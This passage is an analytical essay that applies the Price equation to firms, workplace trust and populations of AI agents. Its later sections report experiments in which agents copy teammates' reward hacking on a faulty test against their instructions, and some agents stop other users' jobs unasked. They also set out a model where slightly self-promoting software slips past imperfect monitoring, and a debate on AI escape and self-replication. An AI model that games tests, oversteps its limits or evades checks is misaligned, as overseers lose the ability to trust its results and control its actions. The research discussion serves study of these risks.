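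A firm's growth can lower labour's share of national income even when the selection term is zero. Had the firm lowered its labour share but stayed at 100, the national share would have fallen only to 56%, so a limit on its growth would have prevented 12 of the 16 points of decline. But total pay in the example rises from 600 to 660, so the result is what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Workers would have earned less if the firm had replaced staff without growing.

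Kehrig and Vincent also found evidence that low labour shares rarely last. A site in the lowest fifth of its industry has a nearly 60% chance of being outside that group five years later. On average, its labour share falls during the five years before it gets there and recovers almost as much during the next five. They call such sites "shooting stars". In the three-factor version of the Price equation, selection also depends on how closely the later trait follows the earlier one, and here it follows only loosely. The national labour share can still stay low if new sites keep replacing those that recover, but the firms with low labour shares would then keep changing.

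These sites earned more per worker and charged higher prices than their competitors, and they did not pay low wages. A factory that raises its price while selling the same goods with the same staff increases its value added and lowers its labour share, which is the rising-star pattern. Kehrig and Vincent conclude that demand played a large part, for example through a popular new product or a fashionable brand, and find that such sites spend more on advertising. Better technology alone should have lowered prices along with labour shares. The role of demand agrees with what Foster and colleagues found about survival among makers of bread and concrete, but differs from the superstar account, in which productivity determines which firms grow.

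### What to measure in firms that adopt AI

The Danish records end in 2010 and the American ones in 2012, before firms could give whole jobs to AI agents. The same terms can describe firms that do, although that application is new here. If a survey found that firms using AI grow faster than others, that alone would not establish selection against employing people. If the adopters already had low labour shares before adopting AI, their growth belongs in the selection term. If they cut staff after adoption and grow no faster than their rivals, the change in labour share belongs in the transmission term. If adoption leads them to cut staff and to grow, most of the effect may be in the cross term, and how it is classified will depend on the interval between measurements. A useful survey would therefore record each firm's labour share before adoption and repeat the measurement often.

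It would also need to measure size by something other than the number of employees. A firm that triples its value added with the same staff has a fitness of 1 if size means workers and 3 if it means value added. Counting workers is reasonable for Holm's question of where Danes work, but it would miss a shift of resources toward firms that employ hardly anyone. An early example is the American link between concentration and labour's share, which appears when concentration is measured by sales but not when it is measured by employment.

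New firms may matter most. In American manufacturing, they have offset the effect of closures because they start with high labour shares. If new firms produce 8% of value added at the end of each five-year period, and their labour share is 10 points above that of the survivors, they raise the average by 0.8 points, which is close to the actual figure. If AI instead lets them start with a labour share 30 points below that of the survivors, they lower the average by 2.4 points every five years, even if no existing firm dismisses any workers.

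## Strategies: how cooperation and cheating spread between workplaces and between AI agents

The founders of a new firm usually bring habits from old employers, hire people who already know the trade and buy software that other firms use. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter called such habits routines, and argued that firms inherit them much as organisms inherit genes. A routine may be a way of setting prices, checking a colleague's code or training new staff. It stays when workers leave, and a firm that grows because of it teaches it to more workers.

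Knudsen (*General selection theory and economic evolution*, 2004) applied Price's mathematics to this theory to clarify what economists mean by selection and what part habits and routines may play in it. In *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, Hodgson and Knudsen point out that the mathematical definition of selection covers two very different processes. One of them only picks out a subset of what already exists, as when the worst bakeries in a town close and the average loaf improves.

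When we treat a routine as the unit of selection (Hull's "replicator"), firms are only its carriers ("interactors"). How much this matters depends on how easily routines spread between firms. Nelson and Winter stressed that much of a firm's knowledge is tacit. Its people can use it but couldn't write it down, so it is hard for rivals to copy. A tacit routine spreads mainly when its firm grows. An AI agent's instructions are already written down, so rivals don't face this obstacle to copying them.

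### Competition between firms and trust among their workers

Cooperation at work is hard for any theory of selection to explain. Someone who covers for a sick colleague or reports their own mistakes helps the firm but ends up somewhat worse off, while a colleague who does neither still benefits. According to the theory of cultural group selection, norms of cooperation survive because groups that have them outcompete groups that don't. If so, people should be more cooperative where groups compete harder. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele tested this prediction on modern firms in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (2018).

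Cooperativeness was measured indirectly, by asking respondents whether people can generally be trusted or whether one can't be too careful. In earlier laboratory studies, answers to this question reflected both how trustworthy respondents were and what they expected of others.

Francois and colleagues' first evidence comes from 614 American workers in a 2004 survey. They defined an industry's competitiveness as the share of sales that its 50 largest firms do not make. It was 87% for used-car dealers and 1.2% for makers of chocolate from cacao beans. Workers in an industry 10 percentage points more competitive were 1.9 points more likely to say that they trusted people, after adjustment for income, education and other personal characteristics. Trust was 4.8 points higher for each standard deviation of competitiveness, compared with 7.3 points for each standard deviation of schooling. The link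 between competitiveness and trust remained after further adjustments for job security, supervision and workplace size, but a single survey can't rule out that something else makes certain industries more competitive and their workers more trusting.

A change in banking law allowed a better test. From the 1970s onward, American states let in banks from other states at different times. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust had not been rising in these states before the reforms. It hardly changed for the first three years afterwards, then began to rise. In the preferred estimate, which removes nationwide changes and each state's own trend, a reform added 1.6 percentage points a year to the share of people who trusted others.

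State averages can't show whether work was the cause, so Francois and colleagues used a German survey that asked the same people about trust in 2003, 2008 and 2013. It had 9,103 observations of 6,447 workers, and in a quarter of the observations the worker had changed industry. Competitiveness was measured from 0, where one firm has the whole market, to nearly 1, where many small firms share it. People who moved to an industry 0.1 higher on this scale became about 4.5 percentage points more likely to trust others, and those who moved the other way became less likely to. The slope printed in the manuscript's text is a tenth of the one in its graph, but only the larger slope fits the standard error. Trust hardly changed on average among people who stayed in their industry. People who moved to more competitive industries did not earn more, and their trust had not started rising before they moved.

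The last test was a game at the Paris School of Economics. Two players each received €10 and could put any part of it into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. Each euro returned only 75 cents to the player who gave it. Every player met a new partner in each of 19 rounds. The median contribution began at about €2 and ended well below €1. In a second version, a pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair. The median contribution in this version started below €5 and soon settled above €6. Afterwards, 67% of the players in the competitive version said that people can be trusted, compared with 51% in the first.

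Players who happened to meet generous partners reported more trust. So did players who met generous rivals, and by the same amount, although generous rivals made it harder to get paid. Francois and colleagues infer that the players had learned that people contribute more than they had expected and applied this to life outside the game, and weren't just grateful for the money.

### Were uncooperative firms replaced, or did people adapt?

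Francois and colleagues list three ways in which cultural group selection can work: successful groups outgrow or outlast others, less successful groups imitate them, or people move to successful groups and adopt their norms. If we treat firms as the units, the first belongs in the selection term of the Price equation and the second in the transmission term. The third contributes to both terms.

Firms A and B each employ 100 people. At A, 70 of them trust others, and at B, 40 do. B goes bankrupt and A hires all of B's workers. The table gives the resulting percentage-point change in the share of workers who trust others.

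| | B's workers keep their attitudes | B's workers become like A's |
|---|---|---|
| Counting firms: selection | +15 | +15 |
| Counting firms: transmission | −15 | 0 |
| Counting people: selection | 0 | 0 |
| Counting people: transmission | 0 | +15 |
| Total change | 0 | +15 |

The more trusting firm wins in both columns, but the workforce becomes more trusting only in the second. When a firm closes, its workers take their attitudes to the next job. Competition between firms can therefore change what people are like only if people adapt to where they work.

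The German panel is evidence that they do. It follows the same individuals, none of whom grows, dies or leaves a successor, so every change in trust is transmission. It doesn't record whether trusting firms outgrew others. The Paris game has no selection either. Losing pairs forfeited their pool for the round, but nobody left the game, and no pair grew or stayed together. The American banking reforms come closest to a test of replacement, because firm closures rose along with openings, but the survey measured residents' trust and didn't record which firms had closed.

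*Competition Builds Trust* (2011), an earlier paper by the same economists, includes the replacement of firms in its model. It assumes that firms with many free-riders perform badly and that fierce competition closes them sooner. In the model, the threat of closure then discourages free-riding in the firms that remain. None of the four tests separates the effect of this threat from the effect of the closures themselves.

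More simply, players in the Paris game may have cooperated out of self-interest. In the competitive version, if everyone else contributes €6, a player who does the same ends the round with €13, while one who gives nothing keeps €10 and gets nothing from the pool. Anyone who expects others to contribute therefore earns more by contributing too, with no need for a norm that overrides self-interest. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) reviews the wider evidence and reaches a similar view. Cultural groups do compete, but people seem to judge their groups' norms and reshape them to suit themselves rather than adopt them without question. If self-interest explains the Paris results, the cooperation should last as long as the rules that reward it. Francois and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether so short an experience has permanent effects.

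### Cheating in teams of AI agents

The German workers had up to five years between surveys to change their minds, but AI agents that can read one another's work may change their behaviour from one round of a task to the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round in which it submitted work.

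The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

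When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of what their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether each submission was accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. The other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking of models may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

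Vaid then planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no mark showing whether it had been accepted. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

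The Price equation is easy to apply to Vaid's results, though Vaid doesn't use it. Let the trait be 1 for an agent that cheats and 0 for one that doesn't. Every agent takes part in every round regardless of its earlier behavior, so all have a fitness of 1, the selection term is zero, and the whole 19-point rise is transmission. Counting copies of the strategy would again make the same change count as selection, but it would treat every new cheater as a copy of an old one, which is only roughly true. In a separate experiment where agents saw no cheat, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. Even the agents that had seen a cheat wrote their own code, so they copied the idea rather than the code.

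The instructions forbade cheating throughout, so the agents that cheated were disobeying. The change therefore belongs in E(we), the part of the transmission term that perfect obedience would remove. Obedient agents could still copy a practice that their owners allow or haven't thought to forbid.

### Why rejecting a cheat gave little protection

Vaid tested whether refusing to reward a cheat is enough to stop it, as it should be if strategies spread only because they make their users grow. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents still cheated.

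Rewards still affected how often agents cheated. Agents copied an accepted cheat much more often than an identical one that was rejected or unmarked, and adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Even a general statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such statement. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, but they could also learn how to cheat from the record. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass it.

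A penalty can therefore lower the fitness of those who cheat, but it leaves the example where others can learn from it. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help. Early warnings greatly reduced cheating. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, but 82% did if it had. In another experiment, after a single cheat that was not marked as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

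Whether a strategy can accumulate over time also depends on how well it carries over from one task to the next. When agents started a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The habit persisted within a conversation but mostly disappeared between agents, so a firm may lose it by starting each job with fresh agents, or keep it by giving them a long shared memory. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't measure how often such episodes start in ordinary use.

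### When successful agents leave successors

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment with real selection among AI agents. In each pair, one agent decided how much of its resources to give to the other, which received double that amount. After each game, the more successful half of the agents survived into the next generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, those built on GPT-4o became less generous, and those built on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable improvement.

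Selection may not explain these changes. If Claude tends to write a slightly more generous strategy whenever it revises one, generosity will rise no matter which strategies survive. The design can't separate this kind of transmission from selection.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) compared selection by profit with random replacement. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions, solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude wrote instructions for its replacement by varying those of one of the five most profitable survivors. One market fined wrong answers, and another charged for tokens, the small units of text that a model produces. In a third, neutral market, the experimenters removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered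 copies of randomly chosen ones. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Version | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points even when success did not affect survival. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance, but it may well reflect a habit of adding detail when rewriting instructions. If so, transmission caused part of the 57-point rise in the first market, though probably less than half. That market replaced fewer than one agent per round on average, compared with two in the neutral version, so instructions were rewritten less often. In the second market, accuracy fell to 10%, so selection must have worked against any such habit.

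Accuracy fell in the second market even though nobody paid for wrong answers. Agents that reason at length use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, so selection for lower cost also favored less accurate agents. The agents didn't know that they could go bankrupt and received no feedback, so none of them decided to sacrifice accuracy. An owner who selects agents on cost alone could unintentionally lose other qualities in the same way.

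### Selection when agents meet in groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, come closer to multilevel selection. They simulated 512 users, each with one of three AI models and an instruction to act selfishly or for the collective good. The models wrote strategies in advance for three games. In the public goods game, players choose whether to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. In the collective risk game, enough players must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows slowly. After playing in randomly drawn groups of 4 or 64, each user compared payoffs with another user, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if they had done better. The table shows the state after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0%, the worst possible total for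 the players, to 100%, the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection kept collective users common in small groups, because chance more often produces a group of four made up entirely of cooperators than a group of 64. They did not measure the between-group and within-group terms, but the rule b × r > c gives a rough check for the public goods game. A contribution costs 1 (c), and the game doubles it to 2 (b) and shares it among the group. In random groups of four, r is one quarter, so b × r is 0.5, which is less than c. Players who always contribute should therefore become less common even in small groups. However,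 many of the strategies that the models wrote contributed only while enough others did, so cooperators lost less to selfish partners than the rule assumes.

The 40% should also be compared with about 50%, not zero. If payoffs had no effect on copying, random switches between the two instructions would have kept collective users at about half the population on average. Selection therefore worked against them in the public goods game even in groups of four, though much less than in groups of 64. It favoured them only in the common pool game, where most of the gain went to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Users of that model made up 84% of the final population, split almost evenly between the two instructions. Perhaps the model spread, rather than the collective instruction, because its strategies did well in small groups whichever instruction it had.

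The groups in this simulation dissolve after each game, so none can grow or leave successors. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares how long whole populations of simulated agents survive. Populations of altruists lasted longest where resources were scarce, while mixed populations did better where resources were plentiful. The populations never competed with one another, but the result suggests that the between-group term could change sign with the environment.

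AI agents can also influence which strategies people copy without changing their own. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and, if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People tend to copy higher earners, while the AI agents keep fixed strategies. AI agents that always refused low offers made people in both roles fairer. With 100 people in each role, one such agent was enough when people copied higher earners only loosely, and about 58 were enough when people almost always copied them. AI agents that always made fair offers had much less effect, and none when imitation was strictest. When offers are fair, people who would refuse a low offer earn no more than those who would accept it, so people don't learn to refuse low offers.

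### One agent each, or one for everyone

Before a group can outgrow others, its members' agents have to work together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user their own agent with having a single coordinator serve everyone. The 77 scenarios covered four settings in which people share something scarce: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for merging code before a deadline.

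The teams did worse than a coordinator in every setting. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result with the computing budget, against 64% for a coordinator using the same model. The gap was smaller in the merge queue, at 81% against 92%. With group orders and bookings, the coordinator met a user's particular request about twice as often. Many agents in large teams did nothing. The proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. The group usually did better in episodes where this happened, so it could gain while one of its members lost.

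Nobody in these experiments copied a strategy or grew, so the experiments involved neither selection nor transmission. They show how a group's organisation can affect its success. If groups reinvested what they earned, those with a coordinator would outgrow the teams, and the between-group term would favour coordination. This partly supports Kulveit's worry that a corporation whose AIs share one goal would outperform citizens whose AIs each serve a different person. But the coordinator in these experiments also served people with different goals, so citizens might gain the same advantage by sharing a coordinator.

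They might not even need to share. In the clinic, each patient's agent had to find an urgent appointment in a full calendar. Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents three extra instructions: book a visit the same day instead of offering an alternative, act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller, and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator without these instructions. The instructions are a routine in Nelson and Winter's sense, but none of it is tacit, so another clinic could copy them quickly.

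## AI configurations: a market in which self-promoting software spreads

The clinic's instructions would spread because people chose to copy them, but an AI configuration could also spread through its own work, if that work includes building or training other AI systems. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model a market where this happens. Every firm in the model maximises profit, and none wants more machines than people need. Yet software that puts slightly too much output into new machines like its own can take over, and the economy ends up producing nothing for people.

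### Machines that build machines

The model has three goods: machines, electricity and a consumption good. People own the firms and the electricity, whose supply is fixed. Each firm buys one machine, which lasts for one round of production, and chooses how much electricity to give it. The machine's software determines how its output is divided. Software of type h first makes h new machines, then turns whatever is left into the consumption good. Every new machine carries a copy of the software that built it. Ely and Szentes have in mind robots that build robots or, more loosely, AI that helps train AI.

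They prove their results for a broad class of economies, so the numbers here are an invented example. Let there be 100 units of electricity, and let H machines together produce 400H/(H + 100) units of output. Since H of those units must go to replacing the machines, people can consume

C = 400H/(H + 100) − H

Consumption is highest, at 100, when there are 100 machines. Each then uses one unit of electricity and makes two units of output: one new machine and one unit of the consumption good. This is the efficient benchmark, and it requires software with h = 1. With 300 machines, each has a third of a unit of electricity and makes one unit of output, just enough to replace itself, so people consume nothing.

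In the efficient economy of this example, a machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of the consumption good can each have a price of 1. A firm spends 2 and earns 2, so its profit is zero, as economists expect when rivals can enter the market freely. Ely and Szentes call such an equilibrium stable if a small batch of machines with altered software, perhaps after a copying error, can't outgrow the others. Each ordinary machine leaves one successor, so an altered machine spreads if it leaves more than one on average.

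### When buyers can read the software

If buyers know which software a machine runs, each type can have its own price. If nobody will pay for machines of a mutant type with h = 1.1, a firm that runs one on a unit of electricity gets 1.1 worthless machines and 0.9 units of the consumption good. The electricity costs 1, so the firm does better to leave the machine unplugged, and the mutant leaves no successors. Ely and Szentes's first theorem is that, under perfect transparency, some efficient equilibria are stable for this reason.

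The theorem doesn't cover every efficient equilibrium. If buyers pay 1 for mutant machines too, the firm earns 1.1 + 0.9 = 2, as much as with an ordinary machine, and the mutant spreads. Both prices are self-fulfilling, because a machine's value depends partly on what the next buyers will pay for its copies. Transparency allows buyers to penalise self-promoting software but doesn't guarantee that they will.

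At the other extreme, buyers can't tell machines apart, so every machine costs the same and gets the same electricity. The mutant with h = 1.1 therefore gains 10% on the others each generation. Only the equilibrium with zero consumption is stable.

### Why small errors escape imperfect checks

Real buyers would be somewhere in between. In the third version of the model, they see a noisy count of how many machines a machine's parent produced. The error in the count is never larger than some number a. An ordinary parent produces one machine, so any count up to 1 + a could come from an ordinary parent, while a higher one gives a mutant away. The harshest response would be to destroy every machine with such a count. A mutant's growth factor would then be

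h × (probability of escaping detection)

Suppose that a is 0.1 and that the frequency of errors falls in a straight line as their size increases, reaching zero at 0.1. The probability of detecting a mutant that makes d extra machines, where d is at most 0.1, is then 50d².

| Software type h | Probability of detection | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.1% | 1.004 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
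| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |

Buyers eliminate very greedy mutants, but slightly greedy ones spread because their reproductive advantage is d, while their risk of detection depends on d², which shrinks much faster as d gets smaller. With more accurate counts, mutants can still spread, but they have to be closer to normal. Ely and Szentes prove that this happens for any nonzero a, however small, and that the only stable equilibrium is again the one in which people consume nothing.

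The proof establishes where the economy ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. In the example, the fastest mutant takes about 2,800 generations to spread from one machine in a million to half of all machines. If better monitoring lowered a from 0.1 to 0.01, this would take about 276,000 generations. At one generation per day, the time would increase from about eight years to about 750.

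The proof also depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that their frequency has no sudden jumps, so very large errors must be very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect the mutant with h = 1.01 in 5% of cases. Destroying the detected machines would cut the mutant's growth factor to about 1.01 × 0.95 = 0.96, and it would die out. A check whose errors have a sharp limit can therefore stop mutants that would spread under a more accurate check whose errors tail off gradually.

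### From a small error to zero consumption

Software that is off by 1% can eventually reduce people's consumption by much more than 1%. If every machine has h = 1.01, the number of machines grows by 1% per generation while the supply of electricity stays the same. Each machine gets less electricity and still builds its 1.01 successors first. In the example, if all the machines continue to run, there are 200 of them after 70 generations and people consume 64 units, which falls to zero by generation 110.

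Scrapping the surplus at random would keep the number of machines at 100 and consumption at 99. But a machine with h = 1.02 would still leave more copies than one with h = 1.01, and one with h = 1.03 would leave even more. A few machines with h = 1 also could not restore an economy that had already reached zero. On a third of a unit of electricity, a machine with h = 1 can only replace itself, as the others do, so its share does not grow.

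Ely and Szentes don't use the Price equation, but it applies to the version of their model in which buyers can't tell machines apart. If we count machines and take h as the trait, a machine's fitness is h itself. The selection term is then the covariance of h with itself, which is its variance, so any variation in h raises its average. If we count firms, there is no selection, because every firm makes zero profit whichever machine it runs, so competition selects among AI configurations without making any owner richer than another.

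### What obedience would change

Firms in the model can unplug a machine but can't tell it how to divide its output. An obedient machine would follow its new owner's instructions, whatever its parent had done. Machines would then no longer inherit h, and buyers would not need to guess it. A copying error that altered h would be a failure of obedience, which belongs in E(we). Ely and Szentes also analyse an economy where firms choose h themselves, and its only equilibrium is efficient.

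Obedience would not cover traits that owners have no wishes about. At the efficient prices, a firm earns the same from a machine as from a unit of the consumption good, so it may not care what h is and may leave the default in place. A default that nobody checks can be inherited and selected much like the hidden h in the model.

An owner could also order its obedient machines to build only machines. Suppose that 100 people each own one machine and one unit of electricity, and that one of them gives this order. At the efficient prices, this owner has two machines after one generation and three after two, gaining only one per generation because every machine beyond the first earns just enough to replace itself. The mutant's copies, by contrast, multiply. Unsuspecting firms pay for the electricity those copies use, but this owner has to buy any electricity beyond its own unit.

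If half of the owners did the same and the other half spent all their income, the number of machines would settle at about 173. The builders would bid up the price of electricity from 1 to 1.6. The spenders, who live by selling their electricity, would consume 80 units in total instead of 50, and the builders would consume nothing. Consumption would fall to zero only if the builders came to own all the electricity, for example by buying power stations from people who preferred money now. That would be selection among owners, like the contest between the patient C and the impatient D.

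### Natural selection or breeding

Beyond the risk from hidden software, Hendrycks (2023), an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and armies will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: there are many AI systems, they differ in how well they do, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. Evolution usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism arises only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or partners who can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances would hold between humans and far more capable AI systems.

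The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but think the conditions are too weak to support this conclusion, since dog breeding meets them too. In the wild, small random changes accumulate along separate family lines without a plan, whereas engineers introduce changes on purpose, borrow them from rival systems, and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Engineers can also select for docility, as animal breeders have done. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger.

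The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this danger is close. Their April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*) distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Their examples of an ecosystem scenario include Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and parasites of parasites evolved there without anyone designing them.

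The two sides disagree about where current methods belong. Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine is moving toward an ecosystem. The system picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that humans chose the tests, which are sets of programming problems, and that an agent's score largely determines whether it gets descendants. Boudry is right about who sets the criteria. But a breeder who sets them can still get a result nobody wanted, such as the inaccurate agents in the arithmetic market that charged for tokens.

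Müller and colleagues raise the related objection that breeding cows for milk doesn't make them harder to control, but breeding AI for intelligence might. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example shows that a system can become skilled at a closed task without trying to escape, but it is weaker evidence about agents that write code and use networks, because a chess program only outputs chess moves.

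In July 2026, Boudry published a shorter version of the argument as a letter in the same journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, because they can't follow what happens inside them, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that dog breeders knew nothing of genetics either. Ely and Szentes's model shows how such breeding could go wrong. Its firms act as breeders who can unplug any machine they recognise as wasteful, but a difference too small for them to notice still spreads if it raises the number of copies. Similarly, a dog breeder who ignored litter size would slowly end up with dogs that have larger litters.

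Müller and colleagues argue that escape is possible, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to, or broke into other computers to do so. They add that this ability didn't come from evolution but could start an evolutionary process. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Escape alone would not amount to selection, because identical copies would not meet Lewontin's conditions.

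Both sides expect that copies would be hard to remove if they began to evolve freely. Any measure that destroys most of them leaves the ones best able to survive it, as antibiotics do with bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how much ability to evolve a system has gained, since the line between breeder and ecosystem is hard to enforce without a threshold.

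### Many owners as many breeders

Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) are public. A company may select for docility, while its customers select for whatever holds people's attention and criminals select for skill at attack. Boudry replies that this was normal for domestication. Thousands of people bred dogs in different directions, which made it less likely that all dogs would share one bad trait. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry uses fighting dogs to show that the outcome depends on what breeders want.

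Obedient AI fits this picture well, since each owner gets the AI that it wants. But the argument from diversity assumes that the breeders themselves stay equally important. Neither side uses the Price equation, but it shows what can happen if some breeders outgrow others. Suppose that an insurer and a trading firm each run 100 AI agents, some of which have a cautious configuration that double-checks its work. Both owners want more caution and get it:

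| | Agents at start | Cautious at start | Agents at end | Cautious at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 100 | 80 (80%) | 120 | 102 (85%) |
| Trading firm | 100 | 20 (20%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
| Together | 200 | 100 (50%) | 320 | 152 (47.5%) |

The within-owner term is +0.08, which reflects the owners' choices. The between-owner term is −0.12, because the trading firm grew faster and uses fewer cautious agents. Their sum, −0.04, divided by the average growth factor of 1.6, gives the fall of 0.025. The whole population became less cautious even though every agent did what its owner intended and both owners selected for caution.

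This resembles a breeder scenario within each owner's operation, because the owner controls its agents, but an ecosystem scenario among owners, because nobody chose the criterion by which the trading firm outgrew the insurer. Boudry's reassurance holds if a breeder's growth has little to do with the traits it breeds for, or if customers and regulators reward caution strongly enough to reverse the between-owner term. Boudry cites a claim that competition has had this effect, because companies under pressure to release models also need better tools for aligning them.

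### Family trees on Hugging Face

Developers on Hugging Face often fine-tune an existing model, training it further for a narrower purpose, and publish the result with a link to its parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these links in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* to draw family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models. One tree has 147 members over five generations. It starts from an IBM language model with 18 children, only 2 of which have descendants. Counting only children would miss most of this difference in success. Accordingly, Vallier's (2025) theory of AI systems that compete by copying themselves treats the lineage, rather than the single copy, as the unit.

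Laufer and colleagues compared the models' labels, which list details such as licence, language and task. Models from the same family have more similar labels than models picked at random, so there is a kind of inheritance. But siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, whereas random copying errors would leave them closer to their parent. If each child differed from its parent in one of a hundred labels, chosen at random, two siblings would usually differ from each other in two. Siblings can be closer to each other only if developers tend to make the same changes.

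Changes between parent and child models are also frequent. Across about 320,000 parent-child links, the licence changed in 15% of cases, and the task changed in 23% of the cases where Laufer and colleagues could compare tasks. If licences changed independently at this rate, with no changes back, only 44% of lines of descent would keep the original licence for five generations. Among the 20 most common licences, 84% of changes go in one direction along a single ordering, mainly from restrictive or commercial terms toward more open ones. Fine-tuned models list fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly list only English. A child's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's.

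All these changes belong in the transmission term. Finding the selection term would require knowing whether models with open licences leave more descendants than others. Laufer and colleagues do not report this, although their data include the number of children. They suggest that market pressure and developers' habits drive the changes. Both would work through people's decisions about what to alter, which supports Boudry and Friederich's picture of directed evolution.

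The licences also support Müller and colleagues' doubts about control. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same terms, including limits on use. Yet when developers change the licence on a descendant of Gemma, they most often switch to one without such limits. A company might have the same difficulty getting every descendant of its model to keep a safety feature.

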